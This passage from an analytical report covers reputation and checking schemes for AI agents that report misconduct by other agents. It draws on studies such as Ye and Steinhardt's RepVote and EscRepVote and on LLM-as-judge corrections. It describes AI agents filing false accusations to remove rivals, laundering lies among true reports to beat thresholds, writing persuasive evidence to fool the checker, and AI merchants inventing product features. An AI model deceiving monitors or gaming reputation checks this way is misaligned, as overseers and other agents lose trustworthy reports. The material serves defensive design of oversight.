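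The simulation does not show whether EigenTrust contributed anything, because Johnson removed the reputation weights as a whole and never tested the beta scores without EigenTrust. The simulation used no language models and replaced discussion between agents with a simple boost to their accuracy, which made no significant difference to the results. It left out the fast track for uncontroversial contributions and the arbitration of unclear votes. It included the penalties for misconduct and the limits on disputes, but no agent triggered them.

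The scores also measured agreement more than accuracy. An agent's reputation usually rose when it voted with the weighted majority. The simulation did flip this signal 15% of the time, and it penalised agents that had approved contributions the group later retracted. Johnson argues that such a system will tend to give honest agents higher scores, but acknowledges that the argument is circular because it assumes honest agents already have most of the weight. Scoring agents by agreement penalises an accurate first witness, as the deviation test does.

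Johnson also replayed human ratings from Community Notes, the programme in which users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. The protocol agreed with the programme's final decision on 98.9% of notes, and a simple majority vote agreed on 99.1%. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol agreed more often than the majority vote (99.5% against 98.0%), but on notes with more than 200 ratings it agreed less often (95.0% against 98.2%). Reputation plausibly matters most when there are few opinions, as with most incident reports. But only 198 notes had 5 to 15 ratings, so the protocol's lead in that group amounts to three notes.

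### Deciding whom to hear

EigenTrust is most useful for deciding which of many unknown reporters to check first. If 200 agents with no verdicts on record file reports and the receiver can check only 20, the opinions of agents it trusts are better than nothing. A wrong ranking at this stage delays a report or wastes a check, but does not by itself punish anyone. EigenTrust scores show only how agents compare with each other, and they all fall as the platform grows, so a score of 0.08 does not mean the reporter has an 8% chance of being right.

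The receiver can test how well the ranking predicts verdicts. Suppose it divides unknown reporters into a high-trust group and a low-trust group, checks 40 random reports from each, and confirms 18 from the first and six from the second. In the general version of the beta formula, it can then start new high-trust reporters at 0.45 and new low-trust reporters at 0.15, instead of giving all of them the platform's average.

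If the starting score counts as two verdicts, a reporter's own record soon outweighs it. A highly trusted newcomer drops from 0.45 to 0.23 after two refuted reports, and one with low trust rises from 0.15 to 0.58 after two confirmed ones. If checks had confirmed the same share of reports from high-trust and low-trust reporters, the receiver should ignore the trust scores. This comparison is fair only if misconduct is about equally common around both groups, since a careful reporter among honest peers will have fewer of its reports confirmed.

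Ranking reporters by trust can also shut newcomers out permanently. Kamvar and colleagues found that when peers always downloaded from the most trusted supplier available, one peer came to supply almost every file it had. All 20 peers in the test were good, and a different one dominated each time, so its lead depended a lot on early luck. They solved this by choosing suppliers at random in proportion to their trust and giving peers with zero trust a 10% chance of selection. Ye and Steinhardt's generous starting score makes it easier for an honest newcomer to be heard, but also for a dishonest agent to start again under a new name.

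A receiver could likewise reserve a tenth of its checks for reports from agents with no trust. Such a quota may still be too slow for a serious incident with only one witness. Johnson's protocol bars newcomers from reviewing or disputing contributions, but lets any agent file an urgent report about illegal content, leaked personal data or immediate harm. A designated reviewer quickly assesses the report and, if it is credible, hides the content until a full review. If an unknown agent makes a credible report of a data leak, an incident hotline could similarly cut off the reported agent's access to the data while someone reads the logs.

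## Choosing which reports to check, and allowing for wrong verdicts

Reporter scores, weights and trust rankings all depend on verdicts, and most receivers will have few. A receiver needs about 19 checks per reporter to tell reporters that are right 90% of the time from those that are right 60% of the time, with about a 5% chance of error each way. The receiver could class a reporter as reliable if checks confirm at least 15 of its 19 reports, which would misclassify 3.5% of the better reporters and 7% of the worse ones. If the receiver checks one report in twenty, a reporter has to file about 380 reports to collect 19 verdicts, which takes more than seven years at one report a week.

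The receiver can make fewer checks by stopping once the answer is clear. A confirmed report is 1.5 times as probable from a 90% reporter as from a 60% one (0.9 / 0.6), and a refuted report is a quarter as probable (0.1 / 0.4). The receiver multiplies these ratios together as verdicts arrive and stops when the product rises to 19 or falls to 1/19. The average number of checks drops to about 13 for the better reporters and 11 for the worse ones. If the receiver checks one report in twenty, it still needs more than 200 reports from each agent on average.

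### Three ways to spend checks

A check helps with the case at hand only if it could change what the receiver does, so the subjects most likely to be guilty are not necessarily the best ones to check first. With the costs from the first worked example (100 units for leaving a guilty subject alone, 40 for punishing an innocent one and 5 for a check), the saving from a check depends on the probability of guilt as follows.

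| Chance of guilt | Best choice without a check | Expected loss without a check | Saving from a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Act | 4 | −1 |
| 60% | Act | 16 | 11 |
| 29% | Act | 28.4 | 23.4 |
| 10% | Ignore | 10 | 5 |
| 3% | Ignore | 3 | −2 |

A check reduces losses most when the receiver has no good option without one, which here happens at about a 29% chance of guilt. The most suspicious subject in the table is not worth checking. The stakes matter as much as the probability. If ignoring a real leak of customer data would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, a check would be worth 25 units even at a 3% chance of guilt.

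One reason to check the least-known reporters first is that another verdict changes a short record more than a long one. The receiver can use the updated record to weigh every later report from that agent, but the update is of no use if the agent never files again. This rule also ignores what a report alleges, so a serious accusation from a well-known reporter could wait behind trivial ones from newcomers.

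Random checks give the receiver a representative sample of all the reports, and reporters can't predict which of their reports will be checked. But many random checks go to reports the receiver already knew how to handle. A sensible plan is to use most checks where they help most, some on promising new reporters, and a fixed share at random.

### Reporters that never get another verdict

A receiver that checks reports only from agents it believes will make errors it cannot notice. If new reporters start at 0.5 under the beta formula and the receiver ignores reports from any agent scoring below 0.5, it will start ignoring an agent as soon as that agent's refuted reports outnumber its confirmed ones.

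Let x be the chance that this ever happens to a reporter that is right 75% of the time. There is a 25% chance that the first verdict goes against it, and then it is out. Otherwise it is one verdict ahead and has to fall back two steps, which has probability x². So:

x = 0.25 + 0.75x²

The solution is x = 1/3, so the receiver would permanently stop listening to a third of these reporters, although three-quarters of their later reports would be true. It would also stop listening to one in nine of the reporters that are right 90% of the time. Without new verdicts, the ignored reporters' scores would stay low, and the guilty agents they named would go unexamined.

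The schemes that Ye and Steinhardt tested have a milder form of this problem, because a reporter whose score has fallen gets a new verdict only when enough suspicion builds up about the same subject.

The remedy is to give every report some chance of being checked, whoever filed it. Suppose a random 5% of all reports are checked, and a reporter that is right 75% of the time has just fallen below a score of 0.5. It needs two more verdicts on average to get back to 0.5, which takes about 40 reports. This is slow, but the low score is no longer permanent.

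The receiver must also allow for the reports' unequal chances of being checked when it calculates a score. Suppose an agent files 20 reports with logs attached and 100 without, and the receiver checks half of those with logs and one in twenty of those without.

| | Reports filed | Reports checked | Confirmed | Estimated true reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With logs | 20 | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| Without logs | 100 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
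| Total | 120 | 15 | 11 | 58 |

Counting verdicts equally gives this agent a confirmed share of 11 out of 15, or 73%. But each verdict on a report with logs stands for two reports, and each verdict on one without logs stands for twenty. Weighting each verdict by one divided by its chance of selection gives 58 out of 120, or 48%. The receiver has to record these chances when it picks the reports, because it can rarely reconstruct them afterwards. If some kind of report had no chance of being checked, weighting can't correct for its absence.

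The weighted estimate is fairer but less certain, because five verdicts now determine most of it. If checks had confirmed three of those five instead of two, the estimate would have been 65%. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted verdicts that would be as informative:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 120² / (10 × 2² + 5 × 20²) ≈ 7

The receiver should therefore enter this record in the beta formula as about 3.4 confirmed reports and 3.6 refuted ones, not 58 and 62.

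### How much checking deters a false report

Checks can also discourage agents from filing false reports in the first place. Suppose a false report gains the reporter G if it succeeds and costs it L if a check exposes it, and that the receiver acts on every report it does not check. If the receiver checks a share c of reports, and checks never miss, a false report is worth

(1 − c) × G − c × L

to the reporter. This is negative when c is greater than G / (G + L). If checks wrongly confirm a share m of false reports, the receiver has to divide this threshold by 1 − m.

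| Loss if caught | Checking rate needed | Rate needed if checks miss 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 times the gain | 5% | 7% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 14% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 71% |
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | Impossible |

If a reporter loses nothing when caught making a false report, the receiver has to check every report, and even that only stops false reports from succeeding. In one of Ye and Steinhardt's schemes, a small model checked each report but did not penalize the reporter, so an agent whose accusation failed could file another in the next round.

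The condition applies to each reporter separately. If the receiver stops checking an agent because its record is excellent, that agent can gain from a lie, however often the receiver checks everyone else. A receiver that can check only 5% of reports can therefore either make the loss at least 19 times the gain or act on fewer unchecked reports. If it never acts on an unchecked report, a false report can succeed only when a check wrongly finds it true. If checks miss 30% of false reports, a loss of 43% of the gain is then enough to make lying unprofitable, whatever the checking rate. But unchecked true reports will have no effect either.

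Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, derived the same condition for agents that post content online. An honest post is worth 1 to the agent, and a post that breaks the rules is worth κ, or nothing if a monitor catches it. Cheating therefore gains κ − 1 and risks 1, so the threshold G / (G + L) becomes 1 − 1/κ. If cheating doubles the value of a post, the system has to check half of all posts. They also specify that the system must wait until the agent has posted before deciding whether to check, because an agent that knew it would not be checked would cheat.

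The calculation assumes that an agent weighs the risk of a check, which current models may not do. The prospect of an audit made little difference to the agents that Ozer and colleagues tested. Those agents were staying silent, though, and an agent that files false reports to remove rivals may be more likely to weigh the risk.

### When checks are sometimes wrong

In the main calculations so far, every verdict is correct. A more realistic check might be right 80% of the time, for both true and false reports. Ye and Steinhardt used a model to judge which agents had broken a rule, and it agreed with a more expensive model on 81% to 89% of agents, though agreement with a better model is only a rough guide to accuracy.

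Suppose checks reach the right verdict 80% of the time. If a reporter is right 90% of the time, the checks confirm 72% of its reports correctly (0.9 × 0.8) and another 2% by mistake (0.1 × 0.2), or 74% in all. For a reporter that is right half the time, they confirm 50%, so a real difference of 40 percentage points looks like 24. Wrong verdicts pull scores toward 50%, which makes good reporters look worse than they are and bad ones look better. They also increase the number of checks needed to tell a 90% reporter from a 60% one, from 19 to about 73.

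The receiver can undo the average effect if it knows how often checks go wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends a correction for AI judges that statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true share = (confirmed share + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

Here q1 is the share of true reports that checks confirm, and q0 is the share of false reports that checks refute. If both are 0.8 and checks confirm a share of 0.74 of the reports, the estimated share of true reports is (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9.

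The receiver can measure q1 and q0 by running its checks on staged cases where it knows the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the correction still works if the staged cases have a different mix of true and false reports from the real ones, provided that the checks have the same error rates on staged and real reports. The receiver can therefore stage equal numbers of true and false reports even if most real reports are false.

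The correction makes the uncertainty larger. Suppose checks confirm 74 of 100 reports from one agent. If the receiver knew the error rates exactly, its corrected estimate that 90% are true would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If it measured the error rates on 50 true cases and 50 false ones, the margin would be about 22 points. Because most of this agent's reports are true, mistakes about true reports matter more, and using 90 true cases and 10 false ones would reduce the margin to 19 points. The paper proposes starting with about ten cases of each kind, then choosing the rest to shrink the margin as much as possible. In one of its examples, a judge is right about 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and getting the margin below five points takes about 200 labelled cases.

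*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs from different reviewers were similar. In a labelled sample, the classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The formula gives a negative number when the classifier labels fewer pairs as similar than its false alarms alone would produce, and the paper then sets the estimate to zero. The paper notes that the method assumes the classifier's error rates are the same across all the pairs.

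### Reporters that can persuade the checker

That assumption can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well AI judges marked answers from two models, using q1 + q0 − 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it marked answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when it marked answers from Gemma 3. The correction divides by this number, so a small error in it can greatly change the result. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that ranked the less accurate model higher.

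A reporter can influence the judge because it writes the report, whereas Fiedler's models were not trying to influence the judge. For example, checks might wrongly confirm 20% of ordinary false reports but 60% of false reports from a reporter that has learned to write convincing evidence.

| | True reliability | Confirmed share | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 70% | 62% | 70% |
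| Persuasive reporter | 30% | 66% | 77% |

The persuasive reporter already looks slightly better than the honest one, and the correction widens the gap. In Fiedler's simulations, the correction also made the comparison more biased when the judge was weak and its quality differed greatly between models.

The checking model read the reporter's justification along with the subject's recent actions. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could target this model, but they did not test such attacks. Against ordinary false reports, checking with even a very small model improved the result in 11 of their 12 combinations of setting and bad agent, and left the other about the same.

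The best protection is evidence that the reporter did not write, such as logs that the platform records itself. The checker can use the report to decide where to look, but should base the verdict on what it finds there. A useful test is to run some checks twice, with and without the reporter's account. If many of one agent's reports are confirmed only when the checker reads that agent's account, the agent's confirmed share probably reflects its writing more than its accuracy.

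A second check also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's, so a person or a different model should do it. Two independent checks that are each right 80% of the time agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. The receiver can send the cases where they disagree (32%) to a more careful examiner.

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model it grades. Few reporters will file enough reports for that, but a receiver can have people re-examine a random sample of confirmed reports and compare the results across groups of reporters. If people overturn a far larger share of the verdicts for one group, the receiver should stop applying the common correction to that group.

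### Scoring witnesses against each other

Some reports are impossible to check, because nobody kept logs or because applying the rule takes judgement. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes peer prediction, a way to reward honest ratings without knowing the truth. It was designed for cases such as product reviews, where several people rate the same thing.

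Simply rewarding witnesses for agreeing with each other does not work. On the invented platform, a witness that sees an apparent offence should think the subject is 29% likely to be guilty. The chance that another witness will accuse the same subject is therefore only about 20% (0.29 × 60% + 0.71 × 3%), so a witness rewarded for agreement would do better to keep quiet about what it saw.

Peer prediction rewards a witness according to how well its report predicts another witness's behavior. The receiver predicts a 20% chance that the second witness will accuse the subject if the first one does, and a 3.5% chance if the first stays silent. Once the second witness has accused or stayed silent, the receiver gives the first a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to that outcome.

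| What the witness saw | Expected score for accusing | Expected score for staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| An apparent offence | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Nothing wrong | −0.27 | −0.15 |

In both rows, the honest answer scores higher. The scores are negative, but the receiver can add the same amount to all of them without changing which answer is best.

It can also multiply the scores to outweigh a reporter's other interests. In this example, a false accusation lowers a witness's score by only about 0.12 points on average. If the witness would gain from removing the subject, each point has to be worth almost nine times that gain. Chance would heavily affect such large rewards and penalties, because a single score depends on what one other witness happens to do.

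Miller and colleagues point out several limits. Honesty is the best choice for a witness only if it expects the others to be honest, and witnesses could collude. The receiver's estimates of the base rate and error rates must match what the witnesses believe. A witness that knows something about how the other will answer may also distort its report, and AI agents running the same model could easily have such knowledge. Miller and colleagues add that if the receiver can verify the facts independently, rewarding witnesses for predicting its findings would be easier.

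Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) developed that alternative in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. They studied students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can see its length or count its spelling mistakes. If all the students grade by length, they will agree with each other and collect their rewards without reading anything. They proved that no general peer-prediction method can guarantee that honest grading will always be the group's most rewarding option. AI agents could coordinate in the same way by accusing every agent that deletes a file, without checking whether it had been told to.

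Their alternative compares a random share of reports with a trusted evaluation and pays a fixed amount for the rest. An agent will make the effort if

checking rate × (expected reward for a careful report − expected reward for a careless one) > cost of the effort

Both rewards here are the ones an agent gets when the receiver checks its report. If being careful takes effort worth 1 unit of reward and raises the reward for a checked report by 10 units, a checking rate above 10% is enough to make care worthwhile. The agent has this incentive to be careful whatever other agents do.

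Adding peer prediction can make more checks necessary. Suppose that all the other agents are careless, and that an agent loses 3 units by disagreeing with them when the receiver does not check. The checks now have to make up for this loss as well as the effort:

10c − 3 × (1 − c) > 1

The receiver has to check more than 31% of reports instead of 10%. Gao and colleagues proved that, under natural conditions, every general peer-prediction method they knew of needs at least as much checking as the simpler scheme to make honesty the best outcome for everyone.

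The proof assumes that the receiver gives up nothing by handing out rewards, as with points or grades, and that the trusted evaluations are unbiased. It deals with lazy reporters, so a receiver that faces malicious ones still has to satisfy the deterrence condition. But the proof is a strong argument for basing reporter scores on verdicts whenever the receiver can check even a modest share of reports. Peer prediction makes most sense where no check is possible and several agents with no stake in the outcome saw the same event.

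### Paying agents to look

A receiver may also want agents to look for violations or carry out the checks themselves. Alechina and colleagues proved that rewarding agents with a bounty for each violation they find cannot stop deliberate violations completely. If monitors caught every violation, no agent would attempt one. Monitors would then earn no bounties and stop looking, and agents could again gain by committing violations.

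Their solution is to aim for a small rate of violations instead of zero. Agents pay one token to post, and a monitor that finds a violation receives one token divided by the target rate. With a target of 1%, the bounty is 100 tokens, so a monitor earns one token per inspection on average. If cheating doubles the value of a post, the system inspects half of all posts when violations are at the target, 75% when they reach 2%, and none when they fall to 0.5%. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the supply of tokens stayed stable enough for the scheme to work.

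If nearly every incident report is true, a paid checker that confirms them all without looking will seldom be wrong. The receiver can give checkers a reason to look, without tolerating false reports from agents, by mixing in staged false reports at a known rate and rewarding checkers for finding them. Checkers' verdicts on the staged reports would also supply the error rates for the Rogan-Gladen correction.

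The bounty scheme assumes that a monitor can prove what it found. An earlier paper, *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017), considers communities such as Wikipedia, where members may disagree about whether an edit is acceptable. In its scheme, a randomly chosen committee votes on each contribution. A member that votes against the majority loses a token, one that joins a majority for "acceptable" gets nothing, and one that joins a majority for "unacceptable" earns a reward. If 10% of contributions are bad, that reward is close to nine tokens, which makes up for how rarely members can earn it.

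To save volunteers' time, the paper suggests starting with five committee members and adding five more only if fewer than four agree. If each member is wrong 10% of the time, this takes fewer than 5.5 members on average instead of ten. This method wrongly accepts about six bad contributions in 10,000, compared with one or two for the full committee. Choosing members at random also makes it hard to pack a committee. If ten of 500 volunteers are colluding, the chance that two or more of them sit on a given committee of ten is less than 1.5%.

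These rewards depend on agreement, so they have the weakness that Gao and colleagues identified, which is that members that always vote "acceptable" without looking will also agree with each other. Alechina and colleagues expect honest voting to prevail because most members want the community to enforce its rules. That is plausible for Wikipedia's editors but would need testing for AI agents that have no interest in the rule.

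### Penalties based on complaints alone

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that receives complaints but has no way to check them. AI merchants wrote product listings in a simulated market and often invented features to win sales. Under pressure to compete, the four models tested made up 63% to 80% of the features they added, even when told to be honest. Misled customers sometimes complained, but some satisfied customers also complained by mistake.

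The platform lowered a merchant's reputation, and therefore its sales, according to this rule:

penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ), or zero if the complaint rate is below τ

The threshold τ was 7.5%, somewhat above the 5% rate of mistaken complaints. A merchant with complaints from 7% of its customers received no penalty, while one with 20% was penalized for the 12.5 points above the threshold. Yang and colleagues assumed that customers examine a trusted merchant's claims less closely and so complain less often when it lies. To compensate, they set λ at about 3.6, which made the penalty 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with none.

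| Reputation rule | Sales kept by honest merchants |
|---|---|
| New rule | 100% |
| Beta reputation | 96% |
| Flat penalty for every complaint | 91% |
| New rule without the threshold | 89% |

The new rule also gave the best overall result for all four models, counting both misled customers and honest merchants' lost sales. It spared honest merchants without tolerating much dishonesty. When Yang and colleagues told merchants to lie just enough to stay below the threshold, the merchants lied too much and lost their reputations. A merchant that calculated perfectly would have done better, but it could have misled only about 2% of customers.

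The penalty alone hardly changed how often merchants lied. They became more honest only when they received a reminder, after their reputation fell, to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have hurt them. The reminder did not mention honesty. When merchants kept it for the rest of the run, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A generic note with the same timing had almost no effect. This seriously limits the deterrence condition, because a loss that outweighs the gain may not deter an agent that fails to connect the loss with what it did. A receiver that penalises false reports should therefore tell the reporter that its score has fallen, and test whether its later reports improve.

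The rule stops working when lying produces hardly more complaints than honest selling. Yang and colleagues did not test colluding merchants, and the mistaken complaints in their market came from confused customers, not malicious rivals. A rival's campaign of false reports could push an innocent agent over the threshold. The rule also needs enough complaints to calculate a rate, but an AI agent accused of leaking a file may draw only one report.

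The threshold is easier to apply to reporters than to the agents they accuse. If checks are right 80% of the time, they will refute about 20% of the reports from an agent that is never wrong. A receiver that penalises every refuted report will punish that agent, so it should penalise a reporter only when clearly more than 20% of its reports are refuted.

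## Penalising false reports without silencing honest reporters

Checks refute some honest reports, so any penalty for refuted reports also falls on honest reporters. If the penalty is too heavy, an honest agent does better to keep quiet. Ye and Steinhardt compared five schemes, from no penalty to removing the reporter, in their marketing, chatbot and fishery simulations.

### Five schemes

| Scheme | What happens to a report | What a refuted report costs the reporter |
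|---|---|---|
| Naive | The platform removes the subject at once | Nothing, because nobody checks |
| Checked | A small model checks every report | Nothing |
| Backfire | A small model checks every report | Removal |
| RepVote | The model checks once the accusers' scores add up to 2/3 | One mark against its score |
| EscRepVote | Same as RepVote | Three marks for the first, six for the second, nine for the third, and so on |

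RepVote is the beta score described earlier, which starts every agent at 2/3, and EscRepVote starts from the same point. After v confirmed reports and f refuted ones, the scores are:

RepVote: score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

EscRepVote: score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)), with k = 3

Each accusation adds the reporter's score to a running total for the subject. When the total reaches 2/3, the model checks the subject, raises or lowers the score of every contributing reporter based on the result, and resets the total to zero. A new agent can trigger a check alone until a check refutes one of its reports. That refutation lowers its score to 1/3 under EscRepVote instead of 1/2. A receiver that uses this rule should count each reporter once per incident, or an agent could reach the threshold by repeating an accusation.

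Neither scheme removes an agent for filing false reports. A liar only loses influence and stays on the platform until someone else reports it for breaking a rule.

### Laundering

Laundering means mixing true reports with false ones to keep a score high enough to be believed, which here means at least 2/3, the score that triggers a check without anyone else's support. Setting each formula to at least 2/3 and solving gives the number of true reports an agent needs to cover f false ones. The second line is for a fixed penalty of three marks per refuted report, which Ye and Steinhardt analysed on paper but left out of their main comparison.

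RepVote: v ≥ 2f

Fixed penalty of 3: v ≥ 6f

EscRepVote: v ≥ 3f(f + 1)

Under RepVote, an agent needs two true reports to offset each lie, however many lies it has already told. Under EscRepVote, it needs six true reports to offset the first lie, another 12 for the second and another 18 for the third. An agent that files N reports can therefore include at most about N/3 false ones under RepVote, N/7 under the fixed penalty and √(N/3) under EscRepVote.

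| Total reports | RepVote | Fixed penalty of 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 300 | 100 | 42 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 428 | 30 |

The same difference appears in the long-run score of an agent that lies half the time. The score settles at 0.5 under RepVote and 0.25 under the fixed penalty, and continuing to lie at the same rate doesn't lower it further. Under EscRepVote, the score keeps falling towards zero.

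This analysis assumes that every verdict is right and that a single agent lies at a steady rate. Ye and Steinhardt point out that it leaves out agents that watch their own scores and adapt, and groups of agents that coordinate. A scheme that fails against steady laundering will also fail against these, but a scheme that withstands steady laundering may still fail against them.

### Results in twelve settings

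The simulations combined the three environments with four kinds of bad agent, one finetuned and three prompted. Each combination had eight runs. As before, a result of 1 means performance no better than removing agents at random.

| Scheme | Best of the five | Best or second best | Lowest result | Highest result | Checking, where Checked = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.74 | 3.14 | None |
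| Checked | 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 5.07 | 1 |
| Backfire | 5 | 6 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 0.14 to 1.97 |
| RepVote | 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 7.65 | 0.64 to 1.85 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 11 | 1.77 | 4.47 | 0.63 to 1.71 |

Backfire did best where the prompts pushed bad agents to file false reports, because each false report gave the platform a reason to remove the agent that filed it. Its worst result, 0.72, came in the chatbot competition with finetuned agents, where it did worse than both random removal and not checking. Backfire removes a good agent after a single mistake, whether by the agent or the checker. If checks refute 5% of an honest agent's reports, the agent is more likely than not to be removed by its 14th report.

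EscRepVote's results never fell below 1.77. In the marketing setting with the mildest prompt, it had removed about as many bad agents as Backfire by the end, but only about half as many good ones. This makes it the safest choice for a receiver that doesn't know what kind of liar to expect. A receiver that knows it faces blatant abuse would do better with Backfire, at least in these simulations.

Reductions in checking were less reliable. EscRepVote used less checking than Checked in eight of the 12 settings, Backfire did so in nine, and RepVote did so in five. With the most explicit prompt in the marketing setting, all three used more checking than Checked, up to nearly twice as much.

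Small differences in these results may be due to chance. When Ye and Steinhardt tested other values of k, they repeated the k = 3 version with four runs per setting, and its result for finetuned marketing agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76. In that test, k = 3 was best in six of nine settings and k = 1 in none. Larger values were best in the other three, but in no consistent pattern, and Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to chance.

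They also acknowledge that their environments are simplified, that real agents are not just good or bad, and that removal was the only punishment they tried. They suggest testing milder punishments, such as letting an agent act less often or suspending it temporarily.

### What escalation does to an honest reporter

Escalation has a drawback that Ye and Steinhardt's paper does not mention, though it follows from their formula. The penalty under EscRepVote depends on the number of an agent's reports that checks have refuted, not the share. An honest reporter that keeps reporting for long enough will therefore collect so many refuted reports that its score heads towards zero, as a liar's does.

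Suppose checks refute a share q of an agent's reports. After n reports, f = qn and v = (1 − q)n. The score is below 2/3 when

3qn(qn + 1) > (1 − q)n

which simplifies to

n > (1 − 4q) / (3q²)

With 5% refuted, this is 0.8 / 0.0075, or about 107 reports. After 1,000 reports, the agent's score is 0.20, compared with 0.95 under RepVote.

| Share of reports refuted | Reports before the score falls below 2/3 |
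|---|---|
| 1% | About 3,200 |
| 2% | About 767 |
| 5% | About 107 |
| 10% | About 20 |
| 17% | About 4 |

Each simulation run lasted 15 rounds. An agent that filed one report per round and had 5% of them refuted would usually finish with one refuted report or none, so the experiments could hardly have shown this effect.

Refuted reports can come early, though the table assumes they arrive at an even pace. Under EscRepVote, one refuted report among an agent's first six immediately drops the agent below 2/3. If 5% of honest reports are refuted, this happens to about 26% of honest reporters. After that, their reports are checked only when other agents join the accusation, so an agent that is often the only witness may never recover.

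A 5% rate is also optimistic for most platforms. About 5% of the reports from Ann, the careful reporter in the earlier example, would be false if half of her peers were guilty, as in the simulations. In her actual group, 17% are false, and she would fall below the threshold after about four reports. Ben is just as careful but has few guilty peers, so 71% of his reports are wrong, and both RepVote and EscRepVote would soon stop counting them. A receiver that adopts either scheme should set the starting score and the threshold from the share of reports that careful agents get right on its own platform, rather than copy the 2/3.

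### Forgetting, caps and second checks

One fix is to apply a forgetting factor to v and f. With a factor of 0.98, an honest reporter who has 5% of its reports refuted has a long-run score of around 0.78. Several refuted reports close together can still push the score below 2/3, and it would be below that level nearly a fifth of the time.

Another option is to cap the penalty. If the first refuted report carries a penalty of three marks and every later one a penalty of six, the honest reporter's score settles at about 0.76. A cap is gentler on newcomers than a fixed penalty of six, because their first mistake is penalised half as much.

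Both repairs bring back laundering at a steady rate, which escalation had ruled out.

| Rule | Long-run score of an honest reporter with 5% refuted | False reports a launderer can fit into 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| RepVote | 0.95 | 1,000 |
| Fixed penalty of 3 | 0.86 | 428 |
| EscRepVote | Falls towards 0 | 30 |
| EscRepVote with a cap of 6 | 0.76 | 231 |
| EscRepVote with forgetting | About 0.78 | About 175 |

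If the receiver gives old verdicts less weight as new ones arrive, an agent can lie once in every 17 reports indefinitely. If the receiver fades verdicts by age instead, a liar can recover just by waiting, without filing any true reports.

No formula based only on v and f can avoid this trade-off. An honest agent with one report in twenty refuted has the same record as a launderer that lies in one report in twenty, so the formula must penalise both or neither. To tell them apart, the receiver needs to know more about the refuted reports, such as how serious they were, whether they were about the reporter's rivals, and whether the evidence looked invented or merely ambiguous.

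A second check is often the best source of that information. Suppose the 5% comes entirely from checkers that refute true reports by mistake. If a different examiner rechecks each refuted report before any penalty, and independently makes the same mistake on 5% of true reports, only 0.25% of the honest agent's reports lead to a penalty. Under EscRepVote, the agent could file more than 50,000 reports before its score fell below 2/3. This requires one extra check for every 20 reports. If the second examiner mistakenly cleared a fifth of a launderer's lies, the launderer could fit about 38 lies into 3,000 reports instead of 30, which is still far fewer than with a cap or forgetting. A second check doesn't help honest reporters that were actually wrong, so Ben would still need a lower threshold.

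### Building a record and spending it

A launderer can file all its true reports first and then lie repeatedly, instead of spacing out its lies. Under EscRepVote, an agent with 126 confirmed reports could have six false reports refuted in a row and still be able to trigger a check on its own.

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, studied this strategy in peer-to-peer networks, where a participant could behave well until others trusted it, cheat while the trust lasted, and then start again. They wanted the cheat to put in as much good behaviour as possible for as little undeserved trust as possible. Their formula therefore reacts more strongly when behaviour gets worse than when it improves:

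trust = α × recent + β × history + γ × (recent − history)

Here "recent" is the participant's average rating in the latest period, and "history" is an average over earlier periods. γ is small when behaviour has improved and large when it has deteriorated. In this example, α is 0.2, β is 0.8, and γ is 0.1 for a rise or 1 for a fall. If a reporter with a history of 0.95 has only 45% of its reports confirmed this month, its trust drops to 0.35. Without the last term, it would drop only to 0.85. If a reporter with a history of 0.45 has 95% of its reports confirmed this month, its trust rises only to 0.60.

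Bad periods can also count for more in the history. Nine months rated 0.95 and one rated 0.10 have an ordinary average of 0.87. Srivatsa and colleagues suggest a pessimistic alternative that weights each period by one divided by its rating, which gives 0.51.

If the system keeps only the last few periods, a cheat can wait until its bad behaviour drops out of the record. TrustGuard therefore stores older periods in less detail instead of deleting them. One number covers the latest period, the next covers the two before it, the third covers the four before those, and so on. Eight numbers cover 255 periods, or almost five years of weekly ratings.

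These rules need plenty of ratings in each period. If a reporter gets only two verdicts a month, one honest mistake can cut its score from 1.0 to 0.5, which TrustGuard would treat as a sudden collapse. A receiver with few verdicts should therefore define a period by a number of verdicts, not by the calendar.

TrustGuard also reacts only after the cheating starts, so the first lie still gets full trust. The harm that lie does depends on what a good score allows. In Ye and Steinhardt's schemes, a good score only gets a report checked, so a liar with an excellent record still has to get past the checker. If a good score lets an agent have others suspended without a check, it could be worth reporting honestly for a year to remove one important rival. A high score should therefore move a report up the queue without exempting it from the check, except where delay would be very dangerous.

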